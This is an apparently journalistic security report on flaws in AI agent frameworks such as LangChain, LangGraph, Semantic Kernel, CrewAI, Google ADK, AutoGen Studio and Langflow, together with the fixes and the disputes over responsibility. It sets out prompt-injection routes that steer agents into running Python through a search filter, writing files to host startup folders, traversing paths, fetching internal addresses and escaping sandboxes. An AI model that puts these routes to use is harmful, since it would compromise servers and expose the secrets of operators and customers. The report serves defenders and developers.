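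Tal gave no CVE when he told Claroty about remote code execution in LangChain, but he was almost certainly describing LangGrinch, because he spoke of harmless-looking data that becomes an object when reloaded. Some of his details fit LangGraph better. He said an attacker could create an "arbitrary Python class", which LangGrinch did not allow, and he mentioned storage in SQLite, which LangGraph's checkpointer uses. He may have merged the two in conversation.

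One plausible way from LangGrinch to running code is through Jinja2, a template language that LangChain's prompt templates can use. GitHub warns that these templates can execute arbitrary Python code. An attacker could have made the loader create one, but the code would run only when the application filled the template in. Porat had not been able to trigger that step by reloading alone when he wrote about LangGrinch. The published evidence therefore establishes theft of secrets for LangGrinch, and code execution for LangGraph's JSON flaw and for the SQLite and msgpack chain.

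### Repaired versions and severity scores

The table uses the versions given in the GitHub advisories where they are available. For Redis, it uses Porat and Tenable's *CVE-2026-27022*, which links to the GitHub advisory.

| Flaw | Package | First repaired version | Date of fix or advisory | CVSS score | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph JSON mode, CVE-2025-64439 | `langgraph-checkpoint` (Python) | 3.0.0 | 5 November 2025 | 7.4 (version 4.0) | Runs code |
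| LangGraph SQLite filter, CVE-2025-67644 | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` (Python) | 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 | 7.3 | Exposes checkpoints; runs code when combined with the msgpack flaw |
| LangGrinch, CVE-2025-68664 | `langchain-core` (Python) | 1.2.5, or 0.3.81 for the older series | 23 December 2025 | 9.3 | Leaks secrets; builds LangChain objects |
| LangGraph Redis filter, CVE-2026-27022 | `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` (JavaScript) | 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 | 6.5 | Exposes checkpoints |
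| LangGraph msgpack loading, CVE-2026-28277 | `langgraph` (Python) | 1.0.10 | 5 March 2026 | 6.8 | Runs code if the attacker can supply a checkpoint |

Several published accounts differ from these numbers. The Hacker News lists the Redis package as vulnerable before 1.0.1, so a reader might think 1.0.1 is safe. Porat leaves out the package's `@langchain/` prefix, which could lead a Python team to look for a package that this advisory doesn't cover.

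Sources disagree about which release fixed the msgpack flaw. GitHub's advisory and Porat's summary list `langgraph` 1.0.10, but Porat's timeline lists `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1. Both packages probably matter, because `langgraph-checkpoint` contains the loading code and `langgraph` contains the code that works out which classes an agent uses. A team should check that it has at least these versions of both. *CVE-2026-28277*, MITRE's entry in the official CVE list, includes the sentence "No known patch is public", which was out of date once LangGraph released the fix. Porat's timeline also misprints the identifier as CVE-2026-28227.

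The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw could do the most damage. LangGrinch has the highest score, 9.3 according to OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), but its documented effect is secret theft. An attacker can take control of the server by combining the two flaws in Porat's chain, which score 7.3 and 6.8.

CVSS rates each flaw separately, and much of the score depends on how easily an attacker can reach it. LangGrinch is rated as exploitable over the internet without an account. The SQLite flaw is rated as requiring local access and an account, even though Porat's attack arrives in a request to the application. The msgpack flaw is rated as requiring high privileges, because someone has to write to the checkpoint store. In the chain, the SQLite flaw makes those privileges unnecessary, but neither score reflects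 this.

Scores can differ even for the same flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23498 · Langgraph · Langgraph* (2026) gives the msgpack flaw 7.2. Its ratings match GitHub's except on the attacker's location. Its score assumes the attacker can be anywhere on a network, while GitHub's assumes a neighbouring network. The 7.4 for LangGraph's JSON flaw uses a newer version of CVSS, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

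Most teams would still have been right to fix LangGrinch first, because ordinary features could expose it. But a team with a public history search on SQLite was at greater risk from the flaw that scored 7.3.

### Microsoft Agent Framework

According to morphic, which cites The Register, the checkpoint flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework let an attacker use prompt injection to plant a payload that ran on the server when another user rewound the session. The attacker got in the same way as in LangGrinch, and the effect was the same as in the LangGraph chain. A login check on the rewind function would have helped little, because the request came from a legitimate user who was using the framework as designed. Because the server was shared, the code could affect everyone with data on it, not just the user who rewound the session.

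Microsoft strengthened the framework against the attack but issued no CVE. The public evidence is weaker here than for LangGraph. Morphic gives a second-hand account and doesn't identify the faulty function or the saved format, so developers can't use it to work out which preview versions were vulnerable.

Tal told Claroty that Microsoft reworked the framework's entire serialization instead of adding a missing check. He mentioned pickle, but his wording does not make clear whether Microsoft was moving to it or away from it.

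### What the repairs ask of developers

Bound parameters are the easiest repair, because the framework's maintainers change how they build a query and most application developers only need to upgrade. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-67644* describes the SQLite patch as binding the limit on results and "hardening" the treatment of metadata keys. The same release moved filter values in LangGraph's store, a separate component for longer-term data, from hand-escaped quotation marks to bound parameters.

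This is difficult to apply everywhere. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025), published on 29 October, records an SQL injection through filter keys in that store. The checkpointer in the same package had nearly the same bug, but its fix came six weeks later. Other researchers found the checkpointer bug independently during that period, which suggests it was easy to spot once people started looking. Developers can protect themselves from the next such omission by letting users choose from a short list of filter fields.

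Escaping `lc` keys also has almost no downside for developers, because the saving function marks a user's `lc` dictionary as data and the loader returns it unchanged. But this protects only what LangChain saves after the upgrade. An unmarked record that an attacker planted in November could still be in a cache or message history in January. Loading old data safely depends on the stricter loading rules that LangChain introduced at the same time.

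Those rules include an allow-list, so the loader builds only approved classes. The loader also no longer reads secrets from environment variables by default, and it refuses Jinja2 templates. LangChain calls all three breaking changes because some existing programs stop working until someone edits them. If the shop had saved objects of its own `RefundRequest` class, its developers would have to add that class to the list. A developer who turns environment secrets back on to avoid such work also makes old planted records dangerous again.

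The advisory says most users need no changes, but it describes the new default list inconsistently. One passage limits the list to classes in the core package, while the migration guide says common objects from partner packages, such as `ChatOpenAI`, will load without changes. Developers who save such objects should test reloading them before upgrading a live agent.

LangGraph's msgpack fix is less disruptive by default, but also weaker. According to GitHub, version 1.0.10 still rebuilds any type unless the developer turns on strict mode, and only logs a warning for unregistered types. A team can therefore install the fixed version, get a clean result from its scanner and still have a loader that calls whatever function a forged checkpoint specifies. To prevent this, the team has to set the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true or configure an allow-list itself.

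In strict mode, LangGraph permits a small set of standard types, such as dates, decimals and file paths, plus any classes it finds in the agent's declared state. If the shop declares a field as a `RefundRequest`, LangGraph permits that class automatically. But if the shop declares the field only as a general dictionary and puts a `RefundRequest` inside, the declaration doesn't name the class, and the loader will probably block the object when a customer's conversation resumes. The maintainers presumably left strict mode off by default because turning it on could have broken saved conversations in many working agents.

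Strict mode also has gaps. Some checkpointers written outside LangChain can't receive the automatic list, so LangGraph may skip the check and log a warning. If developers have supplied their own function for rebuilding msgpack objects, that function bypasses the list.

An allow-list is safe only if every class on it is safe to load. Before LangGrinch, LangChain's loader already accepted only LangChain's own packages, but those packages contained classes that made network calls and templates that could run code. LangGraph's strict list is narrower because it permits individual classes by exact name, but a developer who adds a class still has to know what happens when a program creates an instance of it.

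Redesigning the format, as Microsoft did, can remove the dangerous feature completely. It can also make every existing checkpoint unreadable unless someone writes a converter, and developers may have to change code that depended on the old format. This would disrupt LangGraph's users far more than users of a preview product, who have few saved sessions they must keep, because LangGraph's users have refunds waiting for approval and months of conversations in their databases.

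## What the framework does with arguments a model writes

LangGraph's loaders were dangerous because stored data could choose which function to call and with what argument. A tool call deliberately gives the model that choice. This is safe only if the model is limited to the functions meant for it and some code checks the arguments before they can do harm. In February 2026 Microsoft published advisories for two flaws in Semantic Kernel. In one, the framework ran an argument as code, and in the other it offered the model a function by mistake.

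### How a function becomes a tool

A developer turns an ordinary function into a tool by marking it. In LangChain, this means writing `@tool` on the line above the function. As LangChain's *Tools* explains, the framework then takes the tool's description from the docstring, the short explanation that programmers write at the top of a function, and reads the types of the arguments from the code. For the shop's refund function, the model might receive something like this:

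```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer for an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "order":  {"type": "integer"},
    "amount": {"type": "number"},
    "reason": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

The model sees only this description, called a schema, and never the function's code. According to Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion*, Semantic Kernel sends the model a schema for every function marked `KernelFunction` and for no others, so a developer can keep helper functions in the same file without exposing them. The mark therefore determines which functions an attacker who has steered the model can run.

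Developers can also keep individual arguments out of the model's control. In Microsoft's example of a pizza-ordering agent, the model chooses the size and toppings from fixed lists, while the customer's cart identifier comes from the login session. Microsoft recommends both practices because a shorter schema uses less of the prompt, which lowers cost, and a fixed list leaves less room for mistakes. They also help with security, since an attacker who manipulates the model can't use it to reach another customer's cart if the model doesn't supply the cart identifier. But the same pizza function accepts "special instructions" as free text, and most useful tools have at least one argument like that.

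### What the framework can and cannot check

LangChain checks a tool call's arguments against the tool's schema before it runs the function. A threat model proposed for LangChain's repository (Kennedy, 2026, *docs*) makes users responsible for what the arguments mean. The table uses a refund to show how much the schema check can miss.

| Check | A call that gets through without it | Who can make the check |
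|---|---|---|
| Type | An amount of "everything" | The framework, from the schema |
| Permitted values | 3,250 for an order that cost 32.50 | The shop's function, which can look up the price |
| Caller | A refund on order 4418, which another customer placed | The shop's function, using the login that the web server verified |
| Use of free text | A reason that contains a piece of database code | Whoever wrote the code that handles the text |

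The caller check is easy to forget, as two of LangChain's own examples on the same page show. `get_account_info` takes the user's identity from settings that the application supplies and the model can't see, while `get_user_info` lets the model write the user's identifier. In an agent with many customers, `get_user_info` would return any customer's record to whoever got the model to write that customer's identifier. The example explains long-term memory, not security, so a developer in a hurry could copy it without noticing the difference.

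An employee's approval can catch some of these calls, but only if the developer requires it. Microsoft Agent Framework runs every tool without approval by default, and Microsoft advises developers in its safety guidance to require approval for tools that change data, expose sensitive records or do something irreversible. Kennedy notes a gap in LangChain's approval step, where a reviewer's edit to a pending call can change the tool and its arguments without the server enforcing the schema. Microsoft also concluded from the flaw in AutoGen Studio that a privileged local service that an agent can reach has to authenticate whoever sends it commands, even from the same machine.

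Free text is the hardest to check because the schema constrains it so little. A city, a file path and a line of Python are all valid strings. Whether a string is dangerous depends on how the receiving code uses it, and in Semantic Kernel that code was part of the framework.

### A hotel search that ran Python

Semantic Kernel can give an agent a search tool over a vector store, a collection of records searchable by similarity of meaning. In its May 2026 post *When prompts become shells*, Microsoft demonstrated CVE-2026-26030 with an agent that finds hotels. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls `search_hotels` with the city `Paris`. The framework discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest.

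To discard them, it put the model's argument into a line of Python and evaluated the line as code:

```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

This small function tests whether a record's city is Paris. The framework pasted the city between the quotation marks without escaping it, so a quotation mark inside the argument ended the string early, as in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer. Here, the rest of the argument ran as Python code with all the permissions of the agent's process.

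The developers anticipated this and wrote a validator that examined the line's structure before the line ran. The validator rejected anything other than a single `lambda` expression, and any expression that contained a name from a list of dangerous ones. The framework then evaluated the line with Python's built-in functions removed.

None of these measures was enough. A valid `lambda` can contain hostile code, so the first test excluded very little. The list of names was incomplete. Removing the built-in functions didn't help because every Python value is linked to its type, and code can follow those links to reach the parts of Python that load modules and run commands. Microsoft's researchers used a single prompt to start a program on the computer that ran the agent.

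The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent had a search tool that used the in-memory vector store with its default settings. Versions of the Python package before 1.39.4 were vulnerable. Microsoft's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), also describes an attack through applications that let users submit filter text directly, which wouldn't require steering a model. Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10 but considers exploitation unlikely, and in March it knew of no attacks.

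The fix mostly replaces a list of what is forbidden with lists of what is allowed. A filter may now contain comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic and fixed values. It may call only approved functions, and the only name it may use on its own is that of the record it tests. A blocklist remains as an extra layer. Microsoft doesn't describe removing the evaluation step, although comparing one field with one value needs no generated code. It probably kept the step because developers also write their own, more complicated filters. GitHub's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026) lists one workaround for teams that can't upgrade, which is to avoid the in-memory store in production.

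### Earlier tools that ran the model's code

LangChain's developers had already found that blocklists work badly in Python. In 2023, the main function of several LangChain components was to run code written by the model. PALChain, for example, prompted the model to turn a maths question into a Python program, then ran the program to get the answer. A user could include a command in the question, and the model would probably copy it into the program.

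PALChain's validator could reject import statements and calls to four functions. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that a built-in function missing from this list could also import modules, and reported it on 1 September 2023. The flaw, CVE-2023-44467, bypassed the fix for an earlier one, CVE-2023-36258, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023). LangChain lengthened the list, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) records that the next flaw, CVE-2024-27444, bypassed the longer list too. Semantic Kernel's validator failed for much the same reason.

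Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* found flaws like PALChain's in LangChain components for maths, databases, data tables and Python, and called one early fix "almost as bad as the initial problem".

LangChain first responded by moving every component that had received a CVE out of the main package and into a new one, `langchain_experimental`. It said it wanted a more robust, production-ready core while experiments continued elsewhere. The move protected people who installed only the main package, but not PALChain's users, because the flaw from September 2023 was in the experimental package. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, still excludes that package as non-production code.

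Frameworks now largely rely on isolation, which lets the model write any code but runs it where it can do little damage. LangChain's current shell tool works this way. Kennedy describes it as passing the model's commands to the shell with no validation "by design" and relying on separate execution policies to confine them. Isolation removes the need to predict every dangerous command, but it must be in place every time the tool runs.

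### When CrewAI's container was missing

CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool was supposed to run Python inside a container managed by Docker, a common program for isolating software. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in a weaker sandbox inside Python. That sandbox's list of blocked modules omitted `ctypes`, which lets Python call functions written in C, so code could use `ctypes` to escape.

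CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) lists this as CVE-2026-2275 and the related failure to check that Docker is still running as CVE-2026-2287. Porat reported both, along with two flaws in CrewAI's tools for reading files and web addresses. An agent was exposed only if its developer had added the tool or set `allow_code_execution` to true, and if Docker was unavailable. Docker can stop for ordinary reasons, such as a failed update, and the agent would have kept working.

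CrewAI first responded to the disclosure by saying that the fallback was documented and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. It conceded that a silent fallback might surprise them, and it was considering an option to stop instead. By 20 May 2026 it had removed the tool, including the container and the fallback, and it now refers developers to outside sandbox services such as E2B and Daytona. The CERT note still includes older advice that no complete patch exists, but in a later statement in the same note, CrewAI says current releases fix all four flaws.

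Removing the tool is the most reliable fix for the framework, but teams that relied on it now have to choose and configure their own sandbox. A developer who instead replaces it with a few lines that run the model's code directly would be worse off than before.

### A way out of the sandbox

Semantic Kernel's second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, shows that isolation can also fail when the sandbox itself works. `SessionsPythonPlugin` runs the model's Python in a Microsoft cloud sandbox that has its own file system. Programs often need to move files in and out, so the plugin has upload and download functions. These run on the host, the machine where the agent runs.

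In the .NET version, someone had accidentally put the `KernelFunction` attribute on the download function. Semantic Kernel therefore described the function to the model as a tool, including the argument that sets where to save the file on the host. The function didn't check that location. An attacker who steered the model could have it write a program inside the sandbox, where the program was harmless, and then download it to a host folder whose programs Windows runs when someone signs in. Both tool calls were well formed, and the sandbox worked as intended.

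The upload function had the reverse problem in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so a steered model could copy a file of passwords or keys into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read it.

Only agents that use the plugin are at risk. The flaw's general rating is critical, but Kentico, whose product Xperience includes Semantic Kernel, rated its severity 0 for its own customers in *Third‑party dependency update* (2026), presumably because Xperience doesn't use the plugin.

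Microsoft removed the mark from the download function, so the model can no longer call it. For developers who call the function from their own code, Microsoft added a check that resolves the full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Microsoft describes the similar protections for uploads as opt-in, so a team that upgrades should check whether it has to turn them on.

The text of GitHub's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026) lists the fixed package as `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core` 1.71.0, while the advisory's machine-readable part and NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* list `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core` 1.71.0. A .NET team should update both packages to that version. The machine-readable part also lists the Python package as fixed in 1.39.3, probably because of the upload function. A Python team needs 1.39.4, because 1.39.3 still has the flaw in the hotel search.

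### Intended behaviour or vulnerability

Framework maintainers argue that a library for running tools can't treat running a tool as a flaw. In its current disclosure programme rules, LangChain describes running developer-supplied code as "expected behavior" and accepts reports of prompt injection only when an attacker uses it to exploit a vulnerability in the framework's code. The rules also exclude most set-ups in which a developer has relaxed a secure default. LangChain advises developers to assume that a model may use any access it has in any way its permissions allow, and so to grant as little access as possible.

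LangChain's earlier rules excluded more. As late as October 2025, they made all tools in two of its packages ineligible for bounties, whatever the flaw. On huntr, which then handled LangChain's reports, a February 2024 report titled "Prompt Injection leading to Arbitrary Code Execution" was marked "informative", with no bounty listed.

Researchers reply that developers can't guard against dangers they can't see, and that most will keep the framework's default settings. The CERT note attributes three of CrewAI's four flaws to "improper default configuration settings". Microsoft takes both sides. In its guidance for Agent Framework, it calls security a "shared responsibility" and asks developers to validate whatever the model writes, but its security researchers blamed the Semantic Kernel flaws on the framework and its tools.

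The hotel search supports the researchers' position. The developer in Microsoft's example offered a search by city without writing a filter, and the framework's default code turned the city into Python. A developer could have blocked the attack by accepting only cities from a fixed list, and Intelligibberish's *Two Critical Flaws in Microsoft's AI SDK* (2026), a second-hand source, quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation against letting a model's input set filters. But following that warning would have meant not using the search tool as Microsoft supplied it. The flaw would also count under LangChain's current rules, since the prompt injection is only the means of attacking the framework's own default code.

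The download function is an even clearer case, because Microsoft says it exposed the function by accident, so the exposure was not intended behaviour. Developers could work around the problem with a filter that inspects the path in each call to the function. But to write one in advance, they would have had to know that adding a tool for running Python also let the model write files to the host. The maintainers' argument is stronger for the cases that remain after the fix. If a developer now deliberately offers the model a function that writes to any path, Semantic Kernel has no way to determine whether that was a mistake.

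The same goes for most of the shop's own tools. No framework can include a rule in advance that a refund on order 4417 should never exceed 32.50, so the shop has to write it. It is reasonable to expect whoever writes the code that interprets an argument to make that code safe for any value the schema permits. By that standard, Microsoft was responsible for fixing both Semantic Kernel flaws. Responsibility for CrewAI's fallback is less clear. Developers had to turn on code execution themselves, and the documentation described what would happen without Docker. But the framework was designed to continue with less protection rather than stop, and a developer who had tested the agent with Docker running would have had no sign of the change.

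The division also leaves out code that developers copy from the framework's documentation. As of November 2026, LangChain's page on tools includes a calculator that passes the model's text to `eval`, the same Python function that ran the hotel filter. LangChain's rules exclude both examples and the developer's own code. If the shop copied the calculator into its support agent, anyone who could steer the model could run Python on the server. No LangChain advisory would warn about it, because the faulty line would be in the shop's own code.

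## File readers and development servers shipped with the framework

A developer who copies LangChain's calculator can see the line that runs the model's text, but frameworks also include ready-made components that few developers inspect. CrewAI has readers for PDFs, JSON files and web pages, and Google's ADK and Microsoft's AutoGen both have small web servers for testing an agent before customers use it. These components save a lot of work, but they often do more than the developer wanted or accept requests from people the developer didn't expect.

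### A PDF parser behind a request for text

Suppose a customer attaches a PDF receipt to the complaint about order 4417, and the shop's agent, which runs on CrewAI, needs only the text. Tal told Claroty that CrewAI passed such documents to a PDF parser that had existed since 2005 and called its text-extraction function. That function also processed images, fonts, compressed data and "actions", which are instructions inside a PDF, such as opening a link. Tal doubted that CrewAI's developers knew how much the function did.

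To extract text from a PDF, a file reader has to do some decoding, because the text is usually compressed and often stored as numeric codes that can only be turned back into letters with a table in the font. A general-purpose parser may also process images and actions, which contribute nothing to the text, and whoever wrote the document can then try to exploit any bug in the code that handles them.

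Older parsers are often written in C or C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. For example, a program reserves a block of memory for a font and releases it afterwards. In a use-after-free bug, another part of the program keeps the old address and uses it after the release. By then the block may contain something else, such as bytes from an image in the same file. If the program reads the location of its next instruction from that block, the person who made the image can choose what code runs. Python releases memory automatically, so a developer who writes only Python may never have seen this kind of bug, but a Python package can contain a parser written in C.

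The PDF flaw was probably a use-after-free, though Tal did not say so outright. Callahan lists that class among the eleven flaws from the Black Hat talk, and the other flaws described from the talk are mistakes in handling data, not memory. Tal also did not name the parser or the affected versions of CrewAI, so a team can't use his account to check its own agent. The team can still find out which PDF library the agent loads and update it.

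### File paths that leave their folder

LangChain's `load_prompt` function loads a saved prompt from a configuration file. The configuration can point to a second file that contains the prompt's text, so a developer can keep long instructions separately. The function expects a path like the first of these, but someone who can edit the configuration could write the second:

```
templates/refund.txt
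templates/../../private/keys.txt
```

Each `..` moves up one folder, so the second path leaves the project's templates and ends in a folder that the prompt was never meant to use, which is called path traversal. The vulnerability in LangChain, CVE-2026-34070, lets an attacker load files that the agent's server can read. The contents become part of a prompt, so the attacker also needs a way to see them, such as an agent that repeats its instructions or a page that displays the loaded prompt.

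The flaw exposes applications that accept prompt configurations from outsiders, perhaps because users can share prompts or import them from a public collection. An attacker can't use it against an agent whose prompts all come from its own developers. The Executive Brief's *3 AI agent frameworks let attackers reach your keys and shells* groups this flaw, which it credits to the security company Cyera among others, with bugs that lead to remote code execution. Reading a file does less harm than running code, although a file of keys may let the attacker log in somewhere else.

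CrewAI's JSON loader had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-2285, that was easier for an attacker to reach. CERT/CC, the coordination centre that published the notice on CrewAI's container failures, found that the loader read files without checking their paths. The model supplies the path when it calls the tool, so an attacker could exploit the flaw through prompt injection. A path check like the one Microsoft added to Semantic Kernel's download function would prevent both flaws.

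### Web addresses that point inwards

The agent's server usually runs inside the company's network, where it can reach machines that outsiders can't. In server-side request forgery, an attacker exploits this access by getting the server to fetch an address of their choice. CrewAI had this flaw (CVE-2026-2286) because its search tools for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an agent looks up documents and adds them to its prompt, did not properly validate the web addresses they received at runtime.

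In the shop, a customer might ask the agent to check a product page but give it the address of an internal stock system instead. The agent would fetch that page and might quote it in the reply. Many cloud servers also have a more valuable target, a metadata service. This is an internal address where programs on the server can look up information about that server, sometimes including temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. CERT/CC's notice covers content from both internal and cloud services.

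Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package* (2026) lists 1.14.0 as the fixed version. But in July a second flaw appeared in CrewAI's function for validating addresses. According to OSV's *CrewAI < 1.15.1 SSRF Filter Bypass via HTTP Redirect in Scrape Tools* (2026), the function looked up the address once, compared the result with a blocklist and returned the original address unchanged.

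The tool checked the address and then fetched the page as a separate step, so the destination could change in between. An attacker who controls a domain name can point it to a harmless public machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later, a trick known as DNS rebinding. A simpler method is a redirect, in which a public website passes the check and then sends the tool to an internal address. To stop both attacks, the code that makes the connection has to check the actual destination each time, including after every redirect. A team that upgraded to 1.14.0 to fix the first flaw still needs 1.15.1 to fix the second.

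### ADK's hidden assistant

ADK includes a web interface where a developer can chat with an unfinished agent and inspect each step. It also has a Visual Builder, with an assistant that creates new agents from a description. The assistant has to write files into the developer's project to do this.

Porat and Tal found that anyone who could reach ADK's server could use a built-in development assistant, apparently this one. Callahan describes it as missing from the server's list of applications but still reachable through the same web API, with no login by default. An attacker could ask it to write a Python file. Python runs the statements in a file when it imports it, so the attacker's code would run once something imported the new file, as morphic explains from The Register's report. That code could then read the keys in the server's environment and use the Google Cloud service account, the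 identity the server uses to call other cloud services.

Google at first refused to call this a bug, and neither account gives its reasons. The command `adk deploy cloud_run`, which puts a finished agent on Google's servers, also published the assistant's unauthenticated endpoint. A developer could therefore follow the normal steps and put a code-writing service on the internet without knowing that it existed. A maintainer could fairly argue that a tool for writing agents has to write code and that developers should run it only on their own machines, but that argument is weaker when ADK's deployment command puts the tool online.

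Google later changed the software and paid a bounty but didn't issue a CVE. Callahan calls the fix partial but doesn't explain what it left open. Morphic looked for a Google advisory confirming this sequence of events and found none, so the account of Google's refusal comes only from the researchers and the press.

Another researcher reported a very similar flaw, which did receive a CVE. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google Agent Development Kit (ADK)* (2026) reproduces Google's record for CVE-2026-4810, published on 13 April. According to the record, an attacker with no account could run code on an ADK server. Positive Technologies (2026) credits the researcher Yoshizawa and suggests that the fault lay in `/builder/save`, the address where the Visual Builder sends files. This attack route and Check Point's may have shared some code, but nobody has published a comparison.

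Google's fixes to the builder addressed several steps of such an attack. NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v2.0.0a2* (2026) lists the changes of 26 March. ADK now enables the builder's endpoints only with the web interface, limits the file types the builder returns, and checks agents' names so that a request can't import an arbitrary module. Deployments on Google's Kubernetes service are no longer public by default. A proposed addition to ADK's manual, *Compare link*, states that production deployments such as `adk deploy cloud_run` disable the builder automatically and that uploads are restricted by file type.

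That proposal refers to changes between versions 1.27.3 and 1.27.4, but teams should not stop at 1.27.4, because Google's record lists 1.28.1 and 2.0.0a2 as the repaired versions. The record also gives both as the end of the affected range, presumably by mistake, since Positive Technologies ends the range at 1.28.0. Teams have to redeploy agents already running in the cloud, because upgrading the copy on a developer's laptop doesn't change them.

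A third flaw in the builder became public in September. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-79707* (2026), versions 1.9.0 to 1.21.0 let anyone read files on the server by putting a crafted path in a request. Teams that had upgraded to fix CVE-2026-4810 were already running a later version.

### Why the developer's own machine is not private

Google's fix leaves the builder available when a developer runs the web interface locally. Many development tools make the same choice and listen on localhost, an address that always refers to the computer itself, so a stranger on the internet can't connect to them directly. But a browsing agent on that computer can connect to them, and it opens pages written by strangers.

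Microsoft demonstrated the problem in AutoGen Studio with an attack it named AutoJack. AutoGen Studio lets developers assemble agents and attach MCP tool servers to them. In the development version, a program could connect to AutoGen Studio and send it a command to start a tool server. AutoGen Studio ran the command without checking that it started a tool server, so a request could start any program on the machine.

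AutoGen Studio supports sign-in through GitHub, Microsoft and Firebase accounts, but its login check deliberately skipped the addresses used for MCP. The developers expected the MCP code to make its own check, but nobody wrote it. A developer who turned on sign-in would have seen it working on the rest of the application, while the most dangerous connection stayed open to people who hadn't signed in.

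The only remaining check was on the Origin header, in which a browser identifies the site that a connection comes from. AutoGen Studio accepted only connections from localhost, so it would refuse one from a hostile page that the developer opened in an ordinary browser, because the header would contain the hostile site's address. But Microsoft argues that a page opened by a local agent counts as local and is accepted.

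This is the least convincing step in Microsoft's explanation. A browser normally reports the site that served the page, regardless of what opened it, so an agent's browser should report the hostile site too. Microsoft doesn't explain why it wouldn't. The demonstration did start a program, but it ran entirely on one workstation, and a test page served from that workstation would count as local anyway. The argument is stronger for agents that can run code, which Microsoft also mentions, because a program that isn't a browser can put any value in the header. Either way, checking a header supplied by the caller doesn't replace requiring a login.

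For the demonstration, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that summarizes web pages and gave it the address of a malicious page. The page connected to AutoGen Studio, which opened the Windows calculator under the developer's account. A real attacker could have run a program that copied the developer's keys, and planted the link in a comment on a news site instead of typing it in.

The maintainers of AutoGen Studio fixed both the command handling and the login. A program now has to submit the command in a separate request, which goes through the normal login check. AutoGen Studio stores the command under a one-time identifier, and the later connection can supply only that identifier.

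The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases of AutoGen Studio from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. Microsoft's statement that no PyPI release contained the code, which was based on an inspection of version 0.4.2.2, is therefore true only of stable releases. The standard installer skips pre-releases unless someone asks for them, so few people are likely to have either pre-release. But as of June, both were still on PyPI, with no fixed release to replace them. To get the fix, anyone using them had to install AutoGen Studio from source on GitHub, at commit b047730 or later.

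### Langflow, where attackers arrived first

Nobody has reported a real attack that used AutoJack, but real attacks on Langflow have been reported. Langflow is a visual builder in which users create an agent by connecting boxes on a screen, and its server runs the agent. It has 153,000 stars on GitHub. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026), a study for the security company VulnCheck, reports that Langflow is designed to run as a service on the internet and offers a playground where outsiders can chat with an agent without an account key. Langflow's users therefore often have a good reason to put it online, whereas AutoGen Studio's developers could say that nobody should put their tool online.

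CVE-2026-33017 let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* describes attacks recorded by decoy servers that the security company Sysdig ran. Attackers scanned for Langflow servers, sent harmless commands to confirm that the flaw worked, and then read local files and environment variables. They took keys and credentials that could have given them access to connected databases. A company that installs updates once a week would probably have updated too late to prevent an attack, even if it had read the announcement the day it came out.

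CVE-2026-5027 is also a path traversal, but it lets an attacker write files rather than read them. Langflow did not remove `..` from the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could save a file anywhere the server's account could write. If the server later executes that file, for instance as a scheduled task or a Python module, the attacker's code runs. Reiter and colleagues describe the flaw as a route to remote code execution, and one of their decoys recorded an attacker achieving it. The security company Tenable reported the flaw to Langflow's maintainers in January 2026. According to The Stack (2026), the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix it, and the fix is in version 1.9.0.

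### What the decoys recorded

VulnCheck monitors real, vulnerable copies of Langflow that it has put on the internet, which it calls canaries. No customers use them, so almost anyone who breaks in is an attacker, and the researchers can follow what happens afterwards. VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts using three flaws, CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027.

On 12 May 2026, one canary, a machine set up only to attract attackers, began running Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login turned on. Eight days later an attacker used CVE-2026-5027 to get a command line on it. Over the following days the attacker installed remote-control software and an hourly task that would restore access, and on 30 May ran a program that took about 20 seconds to search for credentials. VulnCheck investigated on 8 June, 19 days after the attacker got in, and added CVE-2026-5027 to its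 own list of exploited flaws the same day.

On a second canary, an attacker broke in through CVE-2025-3248 on 22 April and was mining cryptocurrency by the end of May. In June the attacker switched off the system's audit log, broke in again through CVE-2026-0769, and used the canary to scan for other targets. The next day the attacker connected from it to another machine. Both intruders seem to have wanted money. Mining slows the server and raises the cloud bill, but stealing a payment key may leave no sign on the server that staff would notice.

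The figure of 15,000 counts attempts, not attackers or victims, and one automated program could account for thousands of them. VulnCheck doesn't give the number of canaries or divide the total among the three flaws. The canaries were vulnerable by design, so their break-in rate can't be applied to Langflow servers in general. VulnCheck's internet scans better show who is at risk. They found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still running, with the largest share in the United States.

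A separate study by TrendAI recorded fewer attacks. From May 2025 to July 2026, its Langflow decoys captured 1,180 attempts, about 80 a month, against the endpoint Langflow uses to validate code. Attackers exploit CVE-2025-3248 through the same endpoint, so both studies cover that flaw, but VulnCheck's total also includes two others. TrendAI's longer record suggests that attackers kept trying Langflow servers for over a year.

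### How quickly official lists caught up

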